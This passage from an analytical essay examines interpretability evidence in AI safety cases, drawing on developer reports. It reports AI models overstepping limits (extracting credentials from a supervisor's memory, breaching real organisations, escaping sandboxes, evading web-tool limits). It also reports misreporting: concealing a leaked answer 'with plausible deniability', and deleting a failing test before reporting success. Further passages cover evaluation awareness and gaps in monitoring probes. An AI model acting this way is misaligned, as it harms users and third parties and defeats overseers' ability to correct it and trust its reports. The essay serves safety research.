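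The increase in cooperation with misuse is also hard to interpret. The model may refuse some harmful requests only when it classifies the situation as a test. Or the directions for "this looks like a test" may overlap with whatever the model uses to detect suspicious requests, so suppressing them makes it worse at recognizing misuse without revealing any hidden motive. The second explanation fits the results better, because misuse scores rose much more than deception scores, but the experiment can't rule out the first.

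### What was active during reckless actions

Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview for their own work, and the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a user asked for a bug fix and a signed commit, a code change that carries a cryptographic signature. The model lacked the credentials and said so. The user replied that the model had managed this before. The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the source code that handled them, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

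An SAE feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected the supervising program, and grew stronger during the memory search. Another feature, for unsafe or risky code, peaked when the model proposed reading the memory directly. The verbaliser's output described an attempt to extract secrets and labelled it risky.

Anthropic concludes that the model registered the danger but that neither tool clearly shows it knew the action was wrong. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment, and the activations make it less likely that the model made a mistake out of ignorance. This weakens the single-fault claim that the early versions did not knowingly take unsafe shortcuts.

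The features could instead represent the subject matter. Code that reads another program's memory resembles code in articles about hacking, so a feature for risky code might activate on it regardless of who wrote it or why.

In a second incident, two tools gave different impressions of the model's behaviour. A safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave a gap in the script where the user could add the setting later. SAE features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while it wrote this plan, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate and required by the task. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone with only the SAE results would probably have judged the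 model more harshly.

None of this pointed to a separate hidden goal. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned task by unacceptable means. These findings don't refute the no-hidden-objective claim, but they are strong evidence against the all-use claim.

### Amplifying a risk feature made the model safer

When researchers steered the model towards the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the credentials incident, it searched for credentials less often, although they might expect strengthening such a feature to produce more dangerous actions. The model tended to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. Steering away from the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means and no longer seemed to consider looking for credentials.

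In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, but stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature both makes the forbidden action more salient and carries a negative association that can trigger a refusal when the feature is active enough.

A risk feature's activation level is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because high activation might precede either a transgression or a refusal. A developer who trained a model to keep that activation low could also remove part of what makes the model refuse, and would then see fewer warnings from a less careful model. Anthropic says it has never used feature activations directly as a training signal.

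Refusal under strong steering might be an artefact, since steering can push activations to levels they never reach on their own. Anthropic notes that the effect appeared well before the model's writing broke down, which makes an artefact less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The findings of a related experiment are better supported by the model's behaviour without steering. Researchers took real transcripts that ended in a destructive action, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. They cut each transcript just before that action and had the model continue it many times. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards a cautious or perfectionist character, had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow more positive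 emotion activations and fewer negative or cautious ones. An explanation deserves more confidence when its predictions hold both with and without steering.

The team had less success explaining how training produced the behaviour. Task cheating and overeagerness became more common during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so researchers couldn't attribute the changes in behaviour to particular features becoming stronger or weaker. Searching the training data for telltale phrases sometimes worked better. Because the effects of features can change during training, a developer making alignment claims has to repeat its causal tests on each new version of a model.

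### Coming across the answer

In another early episode, the task instructions told the model not to read certain database records because they contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious, writing that the range should be tight but not implausibly tight.

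Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. The verbaliser's descriptions included "I cannot undo seeing this information". When the model wrote that it had seen the answer by accident, features for rationalising theft were active. As the model chose the range, the verbaliser's output described cheating while "maintaining plausible deniability".

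This establishes that an early version sometimes deceived its users, but the written reasoning about the range is nearly enough to show that. The activations add some evidence about motive because they suggest that the model treated its stated reason as an excuse. However, a story about an employee in the same position might activate similar features.

No concerning features were active when the model wrote the broad search, which suggests to Anthropic that the search really was an accident. But the SAE may have missed a concerning feature, because Anthropic suspects elsewhere in the same card that its SAEs lack some relevant features.

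The suspicion came from cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the problem. In one, a user asked the model to do a task without macros (small automated scripts). The model used macros anyway and added an unused variable whose name implied that it hadn't. The verbaliser described the variable as a signal to potential checkers. In another case, the model broke a previously passing test, deleted the test file and reported success. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens, while the SAE showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser because the references were so frequent, and supposed that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. This explanation is plausible because SAEs missed most of the rarer features in an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues.

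The deletion case also has a more ordinary explanation. The prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from making the failing tests pass, so a verbaliser's description could mention grading only because the prompt did. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader caused either action. Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions from a similar tool usually included both a behaviour and its cause but hardly ever connected the two, which is a reason to leave the question of cause open.

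These episodes came from early versions, and Anthropic saw no clear cover-ups in the final version. But its monitoring had found clear cases in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so finding none in a modest number of later transcripts would be weak evidence that the behavior had stopped.

Anthropic also used features to screen transcripts from training. It flagged transcripts in which a chosen feature was unusually active, had Claude group them and discard the harmless ones, and reviewed the worst by hand. This process found a model searching for the files that specified its grading criteria. Researchers chose most of the concepts beforehand and added others they noticed along the way, so the screening is good support for single-fault claims about concealment or manipulation, but it would miss a fault whose features nobody had listed.

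### Concepts on the way to words

A method that could find every deliberate plan, listed or not, would be much more useful for the claim that a model has no hidden objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a tool that might be a step toward this, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output of a function changes as each input changes.

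As Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains, the lens measures an activation's causal effect on the model's eventual outputs and averages it over many contexts. Roughly, if h is the activation vector in a middle layer and s(w) is the score the model later gives to a word w, the reading for w is

reading(w) = (average over contexts of ∂s(w)/∂h) · h

A high reading for "poison" means that activations like the current ones generally lead the model towards saying "poison", whether or not it does so this time. The logit lens, by contrast, does not account for what later layers would do to the activations.

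Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations found this way the J-space. They argue that it works like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. In that proposal, the workspace's contents are available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a person's plan to go shopping, which they can describe, with the circuits that adjust their posture without their noticing.

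In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. They wrote this commentary after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, while the Anthropic team was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. They therefore knew the work well but were not fully independent reviewers.

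For alignment, whether deliberate plans must pass through the J-space matters more than whether any of this amounts to consciousness. If a model could carry out a complicated deception only by reasoning in this space, someone who read all of it could detect such a plan without specifying in advance which plan to look for. Examining a limited part of the network would then support a claim about all plans of that kind.

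Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's processing lies outside. A sleeper agent's reflexive response to a date might also lie outside, as might a slight preference for pleasing answers over true ones.

Averaging over contexts could also hide rare effects. If a direction raises the score of the word "unmonitored" by 5 points in one context in 10,000 and has no effect in the others, its average effect is 0.0005, which would be hard to tell from zero. A trigger that responds only to convincing evidence of real power could follow this pattern.

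### The July breaches

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that staff had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

The internal findings had given a partial warning. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Readers of the card therefore had reason to expect that Mythos 5 might take such actions during a task even when it recognised them as transgressive.

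Most of that warning came from the model's behaviour. The internal evidence contributed the second part, by making it harder to believe that the model simply hadn't noticed. Neither part gave a rate or said where the next incident would happen, and Anthropic's overall rating stayed reassuring until after the disclosure:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
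| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | No new concerns compared with Fable 5, rated very low |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six days before the disclosure, repeated the rating of Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributed the rating's change from "very low" to "low" to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Evidence that the model knowingly transgressed had been available in June but had not changed the rating.

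The misconfiguration makes it hard to infer the models' goals from the breaches. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the breaches were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked back that claim.

If a model believed the real organisations were practice targets, it was doing what the evaluators wanted, and its belief that it was in a test caused the harm. The usual worry is the reverse, that recognising a test makes a model look safer than it is. If the model had instead recognised that the organisations were real and continued, that would be strong evidence of misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense.

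The two cases could look identical from outside, so activations ought to help distinguish them. But a verbaliser might output "cybersecurity evaluation" in both, because the instructions described the task that way. Researchers could learn more by rerunning the task in a sealed copy of the network, varying the evidence that the targets are real, and observing whether the attacks stop. They could then check whether the same representation accounted for the difference each time.

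The breaches are weak evidence about the accuracy of interpretability tools, because even a verbaliser that describes every activation correctly can't show what a model will do in a situation nobody has recorded. They are stronger evidence against the overall judgement that the risk was very low, since that judgement also covered situations outside the tests.

The same problem had already occurred with Mythos Preview. Before Anthropic let its staff use the first version widely, its alignment, interpretability and security teams spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Many of these behaviours occurred in long working sessions, which the automated auditor had trouble imitating, and some were too rare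 to appear in a small sample.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the breaches and said their real-world impact was minimal. They fit the pattern in the Mythos Preview card, where the model treated obstacles as things to get past. The card's findings had therefore indicated fairly well what kind of misbehaviour to expect, but not when or where it would happen or how severe it would be.

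### The latest ratings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases its rating of "low" on the company's August risk report. One supporting claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment. Internal evidence probably contributes to the rating through this claim, since the assessment of Mythos Preview combined such evidence with behavioural tests. Other supporting claims, however, rest on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained the current ones. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

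Models increasingly say they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported significantly more of this in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and noted "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict, and that it therefore also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability.

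In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic thinks the claim based on its alignment assessment is weaker for this model because the model is more capable. It kept the rating at "low" because it thought the conclusion had more support than it needed. Thezvi tentatively agreed with the rating, but worried that treating each model as a small change from the last could keep an argument in use after it was no longer credible.

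The same release included an apparently large improvement. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the model). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

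If the improvement is real, it addresses the fault behind the reckless actions. But a model might also stay inside the sandbox more often because it more often suspects a test, and an artificial task with no permitted solution is easy to suspect. Opus 5.5 did almost as well while voicing less suspicion, which suggests suspicion doesn't explain most of the drop. Anthropic could check by repeating the scenarios with test recognition suppressed, as it did for Mythos Preview's audits. It would first need to confirm that the directions it suppresses still have the same effect in the new model.

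## Safety cases and expert judgement

Anthropic's rating of "low" for its latest models depends on several supporting claims, each with its own evidence. Safety-critical industries have long used a more formal version of this kind of argument, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

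A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For a lift, the claim might be that it can safely carry eight people, and the evidence might be a test in which an identical cable held five tonnes. The argument is that the car and eight people weigh less than two tonnes, that the installed cable is as strong as the tested one, and that yearly inspections will catch any wear. A reviewer who saw only the test result would have to guess at these steps. Writing them down lets the reviewer question them, for instance by asking who does the inspections.

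Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case against misuse. In one, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of causing severe harm. In the other, the model has dangerous capabilities, and the developer argues that its safeguards are good enough, based on what happened when experts tried hard to get past them. The first kind also works for misalignment, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one whatever its goals are, but developers lose this option as models become more capable. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to underperform deliberately on tests or undermine monitoring. The developer of such a model has to argue either that it has no goal that would lead it to do these things, or that it would do little harm if it tried. Interpretability could help most with the argument about goals.

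### A short case that rests on interpretability

Suppose a developer makes the no-hidden-objective claim about a model and supports it with three premises:

1. Researchers searched the model's internals and found no representation of a harmful objective.
2. **If the model had a harmful objective, the search would have found it.**
3. The result still holds in deployment.

The argument depends most on the second premise. The first only reports a null result, which other researchers can check by repeating the search, but that result means little unless the second premise is true. Auditing games provide some evidence for the second premise, but only for faults that researchers have planted, and the premise must also cover objectives nobody has thought of. It also assumes that a harmful objective would appear in the network in a recognisable form. The chess program that plays discovered attacks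 without representing them suggests that this assumption may be false.

How hard it is to support the third premise depends on what the researchers searched. If they examined everything in the network, and the developer deploys that same network, most of the result carries over to deployment. If they only read activations on test prompts, a component that was inactive throughout the tests could become active after deployment.

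A reviewer might be 99% sure of the first premise, 60% sure of the second and 95% sure of the third. The doubts add up to 46 percentage points, so the probability that all three premises are true is at least 54%, however the doubts are related. Removing all doubt about the first and third premises would raise this figure only to 60%. The claim may be more probable than that, because a model can be harmless even if the search was poor. But any extra confidence has to come from outside the case.

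Barez and colleagues recommend stating in the claim how much of the model the search covered. A team should write, for example, that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of components with the highest importance scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. This makes the first premise accurate and shows readers how much the second premise depends on assumptions about the other 90%.

### Listing every feature

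The most direct way to support the second premise would be to list all of a model's features and check each one for danger. The hope that researchers can do this is called "enumerative safety". Shah and colleagues write that if researchers succeeded, they might be able to justify a claim that the model will stay safe even on inputs unlike those in its training. Shah and colleagues call the idea exciting but extremely ambitious, and probably unachievable with the techniques of 2025.

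A safety case based on a list of SAE features would need the list to be complete and the labels to be right. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that picks the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But the team has missed a feature that contributes to deception and has a harmless-sounding description. The list would also leave out any feature the SAE had not learned, and SAEs tend to miss rare features.

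Researchers would also have to recognise dangerous features. Shah and colleagues expect advanced chat models to have many concepts about how their actions affect users and what users believe. Most of these will be harmless or useful. A good tutor, for example, has to notice what a student has misunderstood, but a manipulator needs the same knowledge. Telling harmless features from dangerous ones may require tracing how the model uses them, which is much more work than labelling them. Even then, features that are harmless individually could be dangerous in combination.

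In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older dialogue between researchers, one participant guessed that enumerative safety would have to meet a standard of around 99.9%. Another argued for a similar standard based on how people measure the share of a model they have explained. They replace parts of the model with their explanation of those parts and test how well it still predicts text. A score of 0% matches a crude baseline, such as guessing from word frequencies, and 100% matches the full model. Even fairly weak models score highly on this scale. The participant estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to about the level of GPT-3.5, its predecessor. An explanation that covered 90% might therefore describe only abilities that older and less dangerous models also had.

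The first participant replied that the differences relevant to safety probably lie in a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, so explaining those might be enough. This seems plausible, but researchers would need a way to find them. The dialogue's best example of a well-explained component was one attention head in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. A loose explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific one accounted for 30–40%.

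The parts of a model that researchers think they understand can still contain information that their labels omit. A feature labelled "praise" might also be slightly stronger when the user is a child, and other parts of the network could use that difference. This is a problem for some people's suggestion that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest without knowing what was in it.

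### Whether "very far" is still right

In April 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that interpretability seemed "very far" from the level of confidence it would need to form a significant part of a safety case. They rated probes and sparse autoencoders as giving low confidence and causal circuit analysis as giving medium confidence. They wrote that working out an algorithm directly from the weights can give a lot of confidence, but that nobody had yet done this for a language model beyond toy size.

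Developers have used internal evidence much more since then. Anthropic now reports in its system cards what it found in commercial models using verbalisers and SAEs, and it considers these findings in its alignment assessments. But the survey by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, still concludes that mechanistic interpretability should be one component of a layered strategy and not "a standalone guarantee of safety". It describes a trade-off that has hardly improved: probes need little compute and are fairly robust but provide only coarse information, while more detailed methods can be impractical for the largest models. For a model with nine billion parameters, training one of the circuit-tracing tools can take thousands of GPU-hours.

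The 2025 verdict on safety cases that depend on interpretability still seems right. Nobody has shown a detection rate on natural faults that would support the second premise, and the largest test on ordinary behaviour found no benefit from reading activations. But Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. They would generally not require full transparency before release if a model meets rigorously defined practical standards, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains.

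### Forecasts of a reliable internal check

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In April 2025 he published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability, and he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). This hope rests on the familiar argument that a model can fake its answers more easily than the computation behind them.

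Neel Nanda, a core contributor to Shah and colleagues' paper, used to accept this reasoning. In 2025 he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. By "highly reliable" he meant about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. His reasons include the error built into current tools and the difficulty of proving that something is absent from a network. More generally, he doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

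Nanda wants developers to combine many imperfect methods, including interpretability. Several of the others need no access to activations. For example, developers can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have already concluded that it isn't being tested. They can also ask many copies of the model that can't coordinate the same question, and look for inconsistent answers. Nanda is unsure about the longer term, since large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs that he can't foresee. His view therefore doesn't rule out Amodei's forecast, which can't be judged until the 2030s.

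### Whether a checkable explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for mechanistic explanations will probably fail. They point out that a large model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. That would mean compressing the model by more than a billion to one. If such compression were possible, the model itself could probably have been much simpler. Compression also tends to remove edge cases, where many of the risks are.

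They add that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual circuits. Hendrycks has worked on this alternative, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. They also cite a 2023 study in which researchers spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

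This is a strong argument against summarising a whole model, but a safety case may need much less. An engineer can prove that a large program never writes to a certain file without being able to summarise everything the program does. Software could also check an explanation that is too long for a person to read. Neither point helps much with the claim that a model has no hidden objective, because nobody knows how to state that claim precisely enough for software to check. Studying broader patterns doesn't help either, because finding and suppressing one pattern doesn't show that there are no others.

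The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, start from the same concern about edge cases but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that testing can't cover every input, so ensuring safety requires understanding how a system's parts work together, which lets people anticipate its behaviour in new situations. Explaining individual decisions doesn't provide this understanding.

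Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When people stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect this. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. They ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

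In the CLIP case, functional understanding exposed a fault but did not show that CLIP had no others. Technology also doesn't always need such understanding to be safe. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could learn a lot about its safety from experience because aspirin has the same effects whether or not anyone is studying it. A model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them, so Kästner and Crook's argument is more persuasive for such models than for most technology.

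Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) go further in *Interpretability as Alignment*, a paper from the AI vendor Lexsi Labs, and call internal transparency a basic requirement for aligned systems. They want developers to build models from separable parts and log how those parts contribute to each decision, so that auditors, certifiers and insurers can check what caused it. A regulator could then confirm, for example, that a decision rule complies with anti-discrimination law. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and warn of "explanation theater", compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. Performance is another obstacle, since Shah and colleagues expect models designed to be interpretable to do significantly worse than the best ordinary ones.

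These opinions are informed judgements, not measurements. Nanda's change of mind about reliable safeguards, for example, did not change any tool's detection rate. Counting the experts on each side would also be misleading, because they have mostly read the same studies and Nanda is one of Shah's co-authors. Their reasons are more useful than their conclusions because other people can check them, for example by testing whether CLIP has those neurons or whether an explanation of a component accounts for 77% of its effect.

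### Evidence that people will act on

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that an alarm from an internal method probably wouldn't be enough to persuade people to do anything expensive, such as withdrawing the model. In its hypothetical example, a method flags a proposed action as having very bad consequences that are unlikely to be an accident, but people who study the action and listen to an explanation still can't see what is wrong with it. Redwood Research doubts that the relevant people would be convinced, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. It expects that persuasive evidence will have to include behaviour that many people can understand.

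Internal methods could still help investigators find such behaviour, for instance by identifying an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. Redwood Research cautions against searching too hard, because with enough effort investigators may be able to make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence can also help people interpret behaviour they have already seen. If a model ruined a piece of safety research, its activations might help show whether it did so deliberately or by mistake.

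This argument is about persuasion and doesn't settle how accurate the internal evidence is. It also assumes that someone has to prove the model is misaligned before anyone will act. Under a safety-case rule, the developer has to show that the model is safe. An unexplained alarm from a deception probe doesn't prove misalignment, but it can undermine a premise of the safety case, and the developer would then have to investigate before going ahead. Redwood Research similarly suggests that internal evidence might trigger commitments a company has already made. Such a rule works only if someone enforces it, since a developer under commercial pressure could otherwise explain the alarm away.

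### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

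According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which training has to stop. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not deployment, so a case that met them would not support the third premise of the short case above. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought that implementing it fully would be far better than current practice.

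OpenAI's monitoring system uses internal evidence to help decide which activity deserves a closer look. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first stage in which probes on a model's activations flag possible problems but also raise some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened in suspicious cases. These later stages judge the activity mainly on what the agent wrote and did. Frontier reinforcement learning runs, the subject of the September guidelines, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

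OpenAI also sends the later stages a random 5% of the activity that the probes passed. This is a sensible way to estimate how much the probes miss, but it works poorly for rare events. If the probes miss 14 dangerous actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 51%. That chance reaches 95% only if the probes miss at least 59.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November safety cases had become part of the company's process, along with a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it relies heavily on sandboxes and other security. An argument based on containment is that a model would do little harm even if it were misaligned. This argument doesn't assume that a search would have found a harmful objective, but it depends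 on the containment holding, and the Hugging Face incident showed OpenAI that sandboxes alone were not enough.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models, a task OpenAI has found gets harder as capabilities grow. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, safety cases will have to depend more on evidence from inside the models, even if that evidence has not become more reliable.

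### When internal and behavioural evidence combine well

Suppose a behavioural test and an internal check each miss 20% of faulty models. Only 4% of faulty models will pass both if the misses are independent, but 20% will if both miss exactly the same models, in which case the second check adds nothing.

Most real cases are probably somewhere in between, because some faults are hard for any method to find. Suppose half of all faults are easy and both methods always catch them, while each method misses 40% of the other half. Each method then misses 20% overall, as before. But even if the misses are independent among the hard faults, 8% of all faults escape both methods, twice the 4% that the simple calculation gives.

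Adding a weak check with independent errors can catch more faults than adding a strong one that repeats many of the first check's errors. If a behavioural test misses 20% of faults, adding an internal check that independently misses 60% reduces the combined miss rate to 12%. Adding a second behavioural test that also misses only 20% of faults, but misses three quarters of those the first one missed, reduces it only to 15%. This is the best argument for including interpretability in a safety case even if its detection rate is poor. However, if an alarm from either check stops a release, two independent checks that each raise a false alarm on 5% of sound models would together stop nearly 10% of them.

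Behavioural and interpretability methods may make fairly independent errors. Companies train commercial models extensively to sound friendly and honest, so a model's answers about its goals may largely reflect that training. If the company hasn't trained the model against its interpretability tools, the model's activations have been under less direct pressure to look good. Models that researchers deliberately make faulty have usually had less training to sound friendly and honest, so experiments on them may overstate how well behavioural methods would work on a commercial model.

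Training against an internal tool removes much of this advantage. Shah and colleagues warn that such training makes the tool untrustworthy for assurance. They recommend that monitors differ from the techniques developers use in training, because a monitor is meant to catch the failures that remain afterwards. Even choosing the model version that sets off the monitor least often could favour one that hides its behaviour better, though they expect this effect to be small.

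The two kinds of evidence can also share errors without any such training. If investigators read activations only during behavioural tests, and the model recognises those tests, a plan it would follow elsewhere may not appear in its actions or its activations. If the same AI model grades the transcripts and interprets the features, one blind spot can affect both results. If researchers choose which features to examine based on misbehaviour they have already seen, the internal check will mostly cover faults the behavioural tests already found.

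Developers can avoid some of these problems by using interpretability to improve behavioural tests. In a study cited by Shah and colleagues, people took 35% less time to find inputs that made a model fail when the words that mattered most to its output were highlighted. Anyone can check the failures found this way. Anthropic also observed behaviour directly after suppressing Mythos Preview's recognition that it was being tested, though how much that behaviour showed depended on how complete the suppression was.
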